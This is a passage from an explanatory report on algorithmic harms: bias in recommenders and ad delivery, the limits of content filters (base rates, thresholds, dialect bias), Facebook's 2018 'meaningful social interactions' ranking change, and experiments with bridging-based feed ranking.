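Similar differences appear in chatbot recommendations. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at the image-sharing site Pinterest, describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which a chatbot tended to suggest cheaper restaurants when the request contained a name associated with black people. Each suggested restaurant might still be good. A platform that adds a language model to its recommender could import such a bias even if its own users never behaved that way.

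Herlihy and colleagues warn that measures meant to prevent such harms can cause new ones. Developers have tried to correct ad delivery and image generators, with mixed results.

These figures describe particular models at particular times. Developers have since replaced the versions that Hofmann's team and Bloomberg tested, and newer models might do better or worse. A biased system may also be fairer than the people it replaces. In an experiment published in 2003, from which Sweeney took some of her names, employers gave 50 per cent more callbacks to CVs with white-identifying names than to otherwise identical ones with black-identifying names. Lambrecht and Tucker cite research in which hiring by algorithm was less biased than hiring by people.

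### How clear is the line?

The four cases with the most detailed evidence differ from the T-shirt case in where the harm came from and in how firmly researchers have established it.

| Case | What the software pursued | Where the harm came from | Evidence for that cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent T-shirts | More designs to sell | Violent words in a list that nobody checked for meaning | Strong |
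| Arrest ads | Clicks | Possibly searchers' earlier clicks | Weak |
| Careers ad | Clicks at low cost | Other advertisers' higher bids for women | Moderate |
| Facebook job ads | Predicted relevance | Automatic predictions from the ad's content | Strong, but the source of the predictions is unknown |
| Hospital program | Accurate predictions of cost | Lower spending on equally ill black patients | Strong |

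Bridle's comparison largely holds. In each case the software was optimized for something easy to measure, using a word list, click records or hospital bills taken from elsewhere. Nobody chose the harmful result. The hospital program and the T-shirts are especially alike, because in both a person made one early choice that looked technical and could have been checked with little effort.

These outcomes differ from racial and gender bias in who they harm. The T-shirt program would have printed "Knife Him" as readily as "Knife Her" if both endings were on its list. Random offence like this affects different people each time, so any one person rarely experiences it, whereas bias affects the same people repeatedly. If ten employers look up an applicant and each sees one of the Reuters.com ads, an average of six will see the arrest wording for a black-identifying name and about five for a white-identifying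 one. The difference is small in a single search, but the applicant faces it again with each application.

Bias is also much harder to spot than an offensive slogan like "Keep Calm and Knife Her". A person could read every ad in the Facebook experiments without finding an offensive one, because the harm lies in who was not shown each ad. Ali and colleagues ran hundreds of ads and spent more than $8,500 to detect it.

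The large number of patients made the hospital program's bias visible, whereas the large number of shirts had hidden the violent ones. The program would have been just as unfair with 200 patients as with 50,000, but with only 200 the researchers could easily have mistaken the gap for chance.

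## Why can harmful outputs not simply be filtered out?

A filter that examines one item at a time would not catch the skewed job ads, because each ad is harmless on its own. Abusive posts and frightening cartoons look easier to filter, since a person can often recognise one on sight, and most large platforms use software to find and remove them. The first difficulty is that harmful items are rare, so even an accurate filter can flag more harmless items than harmful ones.

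### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose that 1.1 per cent of videos are harmful and that a filter is right 84.3 per cent of the time, on harmful and harmless videos alike. Both figures come from the study of disturbing children's videos by Papadamou and colleagues. Out of 100,000 videos, the filter produces these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 927 | 173 | 1,100 |
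| Harmless | 15,527 | 83,373 | 98,900 |
| Total | 16,454 | 83,546 | 100,000 |

Only 5.6 per cent of the flagged videos are harmful. The rest are false positives, harmless items that the filter wrongly marks as harmful. If *b* is the base rate, meaning the share of all items that are in fact harmful, and *a* is the filter's accuracy, then

share of flagged items that are harmful = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

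Papadamou and colleagues measured their filter's accuracy on a sample in which 28.1 per cent of the videos were inappropriate. At that base rate, the formula gives 68 per cent as the share of flagged videos that are harmful, so a developer who tests a filter on such a sample will think it is far better than it is. At a base rate of 1.1 per cent, the filter would have to be right 98.9 per cent of the time for even half of the flagged videos to be harmful.

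The real classifier must have raised far fewer false alarms on that collection than the filter in the table. A filter that wrongly flags 15.7 per cent of harmless videos would flag more than 15 per cent of the collection, but the real classifier flagged about 1 per cent, which is the source of the 1.1 per cent figure.

### Where to set the threshold

Most filters give each item a score, and the platform acts on items that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also removes more harmless items. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured how often five commercial text-checking services miss harmful text and how often they flag harmless text. The table applies three of its results to a hypothetical million posts, 10,000 of them hateful. The error rates come from a partly machine-written set of statements, many of which are hateful without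 using slurs.

| Service | Hateful posts caught | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 2,460 | 7,540 | 11,880 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 4,810 | 5,190 | 71,280 |
| Google Natural Language | 6,450 | 3,550 | 387,090 |

Thresholds explain only part of these differences. Given one hateful and one harmless statement, Google's service gave the hateful one the higher score about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for Perspective, so Perspective is better at telling them apart. Hartmann and colleagues think poorly chosen thresholds also caused some of the errors, and want providers to give customers more guidance.

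The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If an item has probability *p* of being harmful, removing it is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *R*

where *H* is the harm of leaving a harmful item up and *R* is the cost of removing a harmless one. At 5.6 per cent, *H* must be about 17 times *R*. An app for toddlers could easily meet that condition, since a child who misses one harmless cartoon has plenty of others to watch. It is much harder to defend deleting 17 people's political opinions to stop one abusive post.

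### What human reviewers would cost

A platform could have people check posts before removing them. Suppose it receives 10 million posts a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. Hartmann and colleagues report that some outsourced moderators earn as little as $1.80 an hour, but the last column uses the T-shirt checker's wage of $12 an hour.

| What reviewers read | Posts a day | Hours a day | Cost a day at $1.80 an hour | Cost a day at $12 an hour |
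|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000,000 | 83,333 | $150,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Only what the 84.3 per cent filter flags | 1,645,000 | 13,712 | $25,000 | $165,000 |

At the $0.40 per 1,000 checks that Microsoft charged in the audit, software could check all 10 million posts for $4,000. If reviewers read only the posts it flagged, their work would fall by five-sixths, so a filter can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. But the platform would still need about 1,700 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, and the filter would miss 17,000 harmful posts a day, which no reviewer would read.

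Reviewers make mistakes too, and the base rate affects them in the same way. If they misjudge about 5 per cent of the posts they read, they will correctly remove 88,000 harmful posts a day and wrongly remove 78,000 harmless ones. They also see distressing material all day, which can damage their mental health.

### Why word lists fail

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It would have caught the most obvious T-shirt slogans, but harm often comes from a combination of harmless words, as when "hit" comes before "her". A word can also be abusive in one sentence and friendly in another, and a list must block both sentences or allow both. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) quotes two test sentences containing "queer". One is a sneer at a gay person, and the other reads "We fought hard for queer rights."

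A filter cannot judge some messages from the text alone. For example, an older sibling might send "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a 13-year-old while planning a surprise present, but from an unknown adult the same message could be part of grooming. The filter would need information about who sent the message and what came before it, which means analysing more of people's private conversations.

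Sabadin and colleagues tested a word list and four machine-learning systems in eleven languages. They used hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. Two of the systems, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, are language models built to screen requests to chatbots.

| Language | Result | Word list | Qwen3Guard (8B) | PolyGuard |
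|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Harmless flagged | 52.7% | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| English | Hateful missed | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | Harmless flagged | 4.3% | 28.7% | 69.0% |
| Arabic | Hateful missed | 100% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | Harmless flagged | 0% | 19.9% | 56.7% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | Hateful missed | 100% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

In English, the word list did worse than chance, flagging 53 per cent of the harmless sentences and only 39 per cent of the hateful ones. The researchers had removed very common words such as "people" from the list. With those words restored, it flagged more of the hateful sentences (54.3 per cent) but also more of the harmless ones (70.2 per cent).

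This test is deliberately hard, because the harmless sentences often contain suspicious words and the hateful ones don't. It also uses the two language models for a task they weren't designed for, and two of the three researchers work for a company that builds systems of this kind. Still, individual native speakers reliably did better than the software in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, so the sentences can be judged.

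### Less-served languages and uploaders who adapt

The word list caught no hate in Hindi written in Latin letters, because its Hindi entries were in a different script. For the same reason, it never flagged harmless sentences, so it looks perfectly fair to people who write this way if we count only false positives. The larger language models were much better than a small one in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic and romanised Hindi, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages was wider with the larger models.

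More training data might help, but the kind of data matters. PolyGuard's training covered both of these languages. Sabadin and colleagues note that developers often produce multilingual safety data by machine-translating English examples, and the results do not match how people write. *AfriGuard* (2026) instead covers ten African languages with prompts and responses that reflect the countries where those languages are spoken.

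The consequences can be serious. Sabadin and colleagues cite an independent review, commissioned by Facebook, that found the company did too little before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Weak filtering may have been one part of that failure.

Filters also influence what people upload. An uploader who wants to evade a filter can revise a video until it passes, while someone who meant no harm may not know what triggered the removal. Papadamou's classifier depended mainly on the thumbnail, which alone gave 63.6 per cent accuracy on the four-label task, compared with 64.0 per cent for all the data together. Uploaders choose their own thumbnails. A filter's accuracy is therefore likely to fall after launch, so the platform has to keep collecting and labelling new examples.

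### Whose harmless posts the filters catch

False positives are harder to accept when they fall more heavily on some groups than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on a widely used set of about 25,000 tweets labelled by crowdworkers. It wrongly marked 46.3 per cent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in English more typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3 against 87.5 per cent, probably because the crowdworkers had labelled so many of those tweets offensive that a classifier could score well by marking nearly all of them offensive.

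The bias came at least partly from the labels. In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues asked people to rate 1,351 tweets. When raters saw only the text, they judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5 per cent of the time. This fell to 33.1 per cent when they also learned the likely dialect. Some raters may only have been trying not to seem prejudiced, but the result suggests that many had mistaken ordinary dialect for rudeness.

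Filtering a language model's training data with word lists can have a similar effect. The developers of C4, a large collection of web text, discarded every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) estimated that this removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English. Only 31 per cent of a sample of the discarded documents were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law or politics, including same-sex marriage.

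The 42 per cent figure is less certain than it looks, because it relies on software that guesses the dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to check texts that the same software had identified as African American English. Even among texts labelled with at least 90 per cent confidence, the speakers recognised features of the dialect in only 23 per cent. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. But the study also found that most of the 16 training-data filters it tested were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English. The filtered data therefore contain fewer examples of harmless African American English, which could make a model trained on them a worse filter.

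Recent audits find that filters are still biased against some dialects, though the bias varies by filter and dialect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a popular open model scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters for image generators on the same prompts, rewritten by a language model in five dialects. One filter from 2022 blocked 15.6 per cent of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4 per cent in African American English and 43.8 per cent in Chicano English, but only 8 per cent in Jamaican English.

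OpenAI's filter had the opposite weakness, catching 26.9 per cent of harmful prompts in African American English compared with 30.0 per cent in standard English. Real speakers may write differently from a language model imitating them. However, random spelling mistakes did not affect the filters in the same way, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the gap. Kim and colleagues largely closed the gap in the 2022 filter by retraining it on equal amounts of each dialect, but for many dialects nobody has enough labelled examples to do this.

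Filters can also penalise people for naming the group they belong to. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. All five audited services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, so a filter may delete a victim's reply along with the insult.

### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

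Even a filter that hides what it is meant to hide can have unwanted effects. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, tested whether people feel better without toxic posts. They recruited Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer and had them install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen 60 per cent, the extension hid posts and comments that Perspective rated as toxic. For another 20 per cent it hid nothing, and for the remaining 20 per cent it hid a similar share of content at random. The researchers used this last group to separate the effect of losing toxic posts from the effect of losing posts in general.

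The main results cover 664 people over six weeks. Toxic content made up 7.75 per cent of what the control groups saw and 0.05 per cent of what the filtered group saw. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the filtered group compared with the control groups, or 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 point on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12.1 percentage points. This figure sounds more dramatic than the averages because a small shift can move many people over a cutoff.

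Random hiding had no detectable effect, and the filtered group also did worse when compared with the random-hiding group alone. The difference was much the same during the 2024 election campaign and in a second round of the experiment the following year. At a twelve-week follow-up, the filtered group's symptoms were still 0.13 standard deviations higher, though this estimate is less precise. The filtered group was no more likely than the others to report a change in their social media experience, so they probably weren't reacting to the idea of being censored.

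Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the most likely explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A user can still learn what her friends are arguing about from a friend's rude post. The effect on symptoms was larger for people who saw more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people connect more through topics than personal ties. Most of the toxic political posts with a clear leaning also came from the user's own side, so hiding them could make her feel that fewer people shared her views.

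The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The loneliness figure comes only from the second round and is based on 342 observations, apparently two from each of 171 people. The figure fell to 0.21 when the researchers added less direct evidence from the first round. They also did not randomly assign people to have more posts from friends, so users with many such posts may differ in other ways.

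The experiment has other limits. It covered a few weeks of browsing on computers, and the main results include only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropouts were spread evenly across the groups. The filter was also strict, hiding anything that Perspective predicted at least a third of raters would call toxic, even if most would not. A filter that hid only the worst abuse might not make people lonelier.

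The researchers say their findings are "clearly" not a reason for platforms to abandon moderation. They measured the effects only on people whose feeds the software had filtered, not on the people whom the hidden posts attacked. They suggest, but did not test, covering toxic posts with a warning that users can click through, letting users choose their own thresholds, and treating posts from friends more leniently than those from public figures.

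### The case for filters

The fall from 7.75 to 0.05 per cent shows that a filter can remove almost everything it classifies as toxic from a feed. It is weaker evidence that the filter removes what readers would consider toxic, because the researchers used Perspective's scores both to decide what the extension hid and to measure the result. Human labels provide a better check. On a large set of comments with mostly explicit abuse, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective caught 79 per cent of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 3.3 per cent of the others. They kept only comments on which all the raters agreed, so real feeds would be harder to filter.

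If a filter had those error rates and 7.75 per cent of posts were toxic, about two-thirds of the posts it hid would be toxic. That is twelve times the 5.6 per cent in the video example. The share is higher because explicit abuse is easier to recognise than disturbing videos among children's cartoons and, in these feeds, more common. Even the video filter would reduce the harmful share of what viewers can see from 1.1 to 0.2 per cent if it removed everything it flagged.

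Filtering may also prevent harm outside the platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues say there is strong evidence that reducing hateful content can curb hate crimes offline, and cite a study by Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz of Germany's law on removing illegal posts. The people it protects may never have seen the posts or used the platform, so the benefit would not show up in a survey of its users.

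## What happens when the objective is changed?

A platform can filter out some posts and leave its ranking formula unchanged, or it can change what the formula rewards. Facebook changed its formula in January 2018, when it began to rank its main feed by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Leaked documents make the results unusually easy to follow.

### Points for conversation

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), as head of Facebook's feed, promised to favour posts that prompt back-and-forth discussion and to keep demoting "engagement-bait" that goads people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends and family, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal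 article based on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

The staff had little more than a month to decide how much each interaction should count. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, then combined the answers with experiments and their own judgement. They settled on this scale:

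| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Comment, message or reshare with at least about five different words | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

A five-word insult from a stranger therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value. The scale took account of a comment's length but not whether it was kind or cruel. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society pointed out that Facebook's notes on the survey don't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

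The change worked by Facebook's main measures, since it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. But in repeated company surveys in the summer of 2018, many users thought their feeds had got worse.

### Publishers and parties adapt

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best. One successful BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. An internal Facebook analysis that November found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative.

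Political parties had also noticed the effects of the new ranking. In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party estimated its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks got the most engagement and that "you use what works".

BuzzFeed and the parties were not neutral. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a party that campaigns nastily has an obvious reason to blame Facebook. Spain was also in a bitter dispute over Catalan independence. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that outside researchers noticed a shift in how party posts performed towards the end of 2018, but could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

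Better evidence came from Facebook's data scientists, who found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". The new formula rewarded reshares heavily. The finding shows that a reshare was a poor proxy for a meaningful interaction, but it doesn't measure how much extra anger the formula caused.

### The corrections

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces how Facebook changed the weight of the "angry" reaction. In 2017, Facebook began counting each one as five likes. Zuckerberg once advised a user to click "angry" to show dislike, although doing so would bring more of the same content. Facebook cut the weight to four in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company cut the weight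 to 1.5 in 2020, and then to zero in September of that year.

Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence. They were as active as before, probably because angry reactions were rare. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied only about 3 per cent as many points as likes.

Facebook staff also wanted to stop favouring posts that long chains of strangers were likely to reshare. The company did this for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that it reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending the change. According to her record of Zuckerberg's response, he was open to tests, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, short for "meaningful social interactions", was the measure Facebook had introduced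 to encourage better conversations.

The scores also had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as much as a billion. Facebook's usual penalty for a suspect post was to halve its score, and a post cut from a billion points to half a billion still came first. Bringing it down to the average would have taken more than 20 halvings.

From 2021 Facebook gave less weight to comments and shares on political posts and more to predicted negative feedback (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021, *Political Content in Feeds*). As a side effect, news became less visible, according to a study of 5.2 million posts by 40 news organisations (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025, *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*). In January 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, began treating political posts more like any others, according to its *Our Approach to Political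 Content*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it would again use likes and views to decide who sees them.

Facebook rejected the Journal's account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) called it "just plain false" that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research, and argued that some proposed fixes do more harm than good. The later corrections partly support him, since Facebook did act on several findings, but he did not address the findings about comments and reshares. A spokesman added that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is true, but the new ranking could still have made them worse.

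### Subtracting points for harm

Another option is to keep rewarding clicks but subtract something for harm. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, a paper partly by Meta staff, prove that this can make no difference at all. In their model the recommender never shows harmful items. A user clicks on a recommendation with probability *p*. Otherwise she picks something for herself, and with probability *h* it is harmful. If λ is the penalty for harm, the system maximises

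*p* − λ(1 − *p*)*h* = (1 + λ*h*)*p* − λ*h*

If *h* is fixed, the right-hand side is largest when *p* is largest, so the system will choose the same items as one that optimizes only for clicks, however large the penalty.

The result changes if recommendations alter the user's tastes. Suppose λ is 5, and the user clicks on dieting videos 60 per cent of the time and cookery videos 50 per cent. With *h* fixed at 0.10, dieting scores 0.40 and cookery 0.25. But suppose dieting videos gradually raise *h* to 0.30, because they interest her in more extreme material elsewhere, while cookery videos lower it to 0.05. Dieting then scores 0 and cookery 0.375. A developer who adds a penalty but treats tastes as fixed would miss this reversal.

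### Ranking for common ground

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that appeal across a social divide. The simplest version compares how different groups respond. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans use a platform:

| Post | Democrats who value it | Republicans who value it | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a Republican senator | 80% | 10% | 45% | 10% |
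| Report on a closing rural hospital | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Ranking by the lower figure instead of the average puts the hospital first instead of the attack. Several platforms already use the principle behind this change in "Community Notes". Users write context for other people's posts, and the system displays a note when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Another version uses software to score the text itself. The software averages a post's ratings for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, then subtracts the average of its ratings for features such as insults and moral outrage. A post with averages of 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.4.

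Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested both versions and three other rankings on real feeds. They recruited Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, and installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. They randomly assigned each of the 9,386 people in the main sample to one of the five rankings or to the ordinary feed. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

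| Ranking | What the software did | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved compassionate, curious and reasoned posts up | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults and outrage down | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which a party's supporters take an unexpected view | Not significant |
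| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

Polarisation here means preferring one's own party's supporters to the other's, measured by how warmly people feel towards each side and how comfortable they are having friends on it. A fall of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the median to about the 49th percentile. The gap in warmth between the parties narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would consider an improvement.

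The combined result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the researchers had planned ten main outcomes. In ten independent tests at that level, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 40 per cent of the time. All five estimates pointed the same way, which strengthens the evidence, although they shared a control group and so were not independent.

People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The researchers don't know why X differed. If the result is right, X's own ranking was not maximising the time people spent there, and a platform could sometimes reduce hostility without losing business.

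Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The drop came mainly from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064), so one of the two rankings that clearly reduced polarisation was also among the least pleasant. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that seeing more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", and the team acknowledges that it had not tested the rankings on users beforehand. Well-being and support for political violence did not change, and news knowledge did not increase even among people who were shown extra news.

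### Moving hostile posts and frequent posters down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) targeted a narrower set of posts. A language model checked political posts on X for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation. Posts with at least four of these made up about 10.6 per cent of what participants saw. Participants' feeds were left unchanged for three days. For the next week, the researchers' extension moved such posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'.

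The 1,256 participants rated how warmly they felt toward the opposing party's supporters from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Both results are only just distinguishable from zero, and the first plausibly ranges from 0.15 to 4.06 points. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this did not last until the final survey.

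The two effects are nearly equal, although the feeds changed by very different amounts. One group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than its control group, while the other saw 23 per cent more. A few well-placed posts may cause most of the harm, but the margins of error are so wide that the similarity may be a coincidence.

In the 2024 version of the paper, the effects on engagement were not statistically significant, but they were not necessarily negligible. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of what they saw, about a sixth less than the control group's 4.96 per cent. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that this group spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

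Another approach is to limit the influence of the few people who post most. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a 2026 study led by William Brady on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Americans used a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological one, or a "diversified extremity" feed. This last feed moved very frequent posters down, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

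The engagement feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. The diversified feed consistently showed less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. Because the diversified feed combined three changes, the study can't show whether limiting frequent posters was responsible. Bluesky's users also lean left, so they may have had fewer opponents to argue with than users of X.

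### Asking users, and letting them choose

Platforms can also survey their users. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of survey. One asks about a particular post, such as whether it was good for the world, and the other asks about the person's experience of the whole service. Unlike clicks, both kinds can capture regret.

Survey answers are scarce. If a platform has 3 billion daily users who each see 100 posts a day, and it collects a million answers a day, it gets an answer for only one of every 300,000 times a post is shown. Even among volunteers for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 16,823 people completed the first survey and only 3,739 completed the last. Those who keep answering may also differ from everyone else.

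Few users answer surveys, so platforms train a model on the answers they have to predict the rest. Facebook, for example, asked some people to name their closest friends, looked for patterns such as appearing in the same photographs, and used those patterns to guess who everyone else's closest friends were (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*). Milli's hypothetical feed used each reader's real answer about each tweet, but a platform has to rank mostly by predicted answers. A predicted answer is still a proxy, though probably a better one than a predicted click.

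There is some evidence that surveys improve feeds. Facebook reported in 2022 that when people's feeds gave less weight to comments and shares on political posts, they said they saw less content that they did not find valuable. The company published no figures with this claim.

Controls give users more direct influence only if they use them. When Facebook introduced a setting for political content in September 2024, users could change the default to see more politics. By May 2025, after Meta changed course, they had to turn the default off to see less. The change also applied to users who had never opened the menu and so had chosen neither policy. Stepanov and Gupta don't say on their page how many people have changed the setting.

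Choosing between whole rankings might suit people better than adjusting individual settings. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) presents Piccardi's extension as a step towards offering that choice, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team is building feeds that Bluesky users can select. However, Moehring and colleagues note that people given a chronological feed often switch back to the engagement-ranked one if they can. They want platforms to offer at least one feed designed for users' long-term benefit, and to make it the default for children.

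### From volunteers to a whole platform

Adopting one of these rankings for everyone on a platform might have a larger effect than the experiments did. Stray's extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. If participants did half their scrolling on phones and the effect were proportional to the share of scrolling changed, changing both feeds would double the effect to about 0.05 standard deviations, which is still small. People who feel less hostile also tend to share fewer hostile posts, so their friends would benefit too. As the sleep-reminder experiment suggested, a platform's recommender can also learn from a changed feed and extend the change.

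There are equally good reasons to expect a smaller effect. The participants had volunteered to let researchers alter their feeds during a heated election. In Piccardi's study, 32 per cent of the posts they saw were about politics or social issues, whereas Facebook says political content makes up under 3 per cent of what its users see. Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025) quotes two outside experts who praised the experiment but warned against generalising from it for much the same reasons. Ordinary users might also switch to another app over a slightly worse experience that volunteers tolerated for six months.

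The largest uncertainty is how creators would respond. A newspaper or party has no reason to rewrite its posts for a few thousand people with a browser extension, but it would if the ranking changed for a whole platform. Stray and colleagues expect creators' responses to help, because politicians who can no longer reach people through outrage might try something more constructive. If the Polish party's account of its shift to negative posts is accurate, a ranking change can substantially alter what professional campaigners post, and perhaps another change could reverse the shift.

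People might also learn to imitate whatever the software scores as constructive. Stray and colleagues had to drop their measure of nuance because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had launched it, people would soon have discovered that padding a comment made it rank higher. Li and Gao's threshold for replies has the same weakness, and so did MSI. Until 2020, a comment of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes on Facebook, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed.

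Tests before a launch are unlikely to reveal how those who produce posts will adapt to a new ranking. Facebook first tried three versions of MSI (meaningful social interactions) on some of its users, but publishers and political parties adapted only once the new ranking applied to everyone. Moehring and colleagues propose keeping a group of users on the old design for at least 12 months after each change. Comparing the two groups would show slow effects on users, but not the full effect of changes in what gets posted, because both groups would be choosing from posts written for the new ranking.

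## Why is bias hard to remove once it has been found?

Changing what a ranking rewards has side effects that are hard to test in advance. Stopping the software from using race or sex seems a simpler remedy for bias. The law forbids certain kinds of discrimination based on attributes such as these, which are called protected characteristics. Facebook tried this remedy in its advertising tools, and outside researchers measured how well it worked.

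### Deleting sex from the data

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people, such as past customers, and finds other users who resemble them. After the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued over housing ads, Facebook agreed in 2019 to restrict the tool for housing, job and credit ads. The restricted version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored age, gender, postcode, school, relationship status, and religious and political views.

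Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the ordinary tool with the restricted one. They uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters whose sex they knew from public records, then showed a plain ad for Google's search engine to the audiences that each tool produced. When the list held only women, the ordinary tool's audience was 96.1 per cent female and the restricted tool's was 91.2 per cent. When the list was half men, the ordinary tool's audience was only about 30 per cent female. So deleting gender removed very little of the skew. The results for age were similar.

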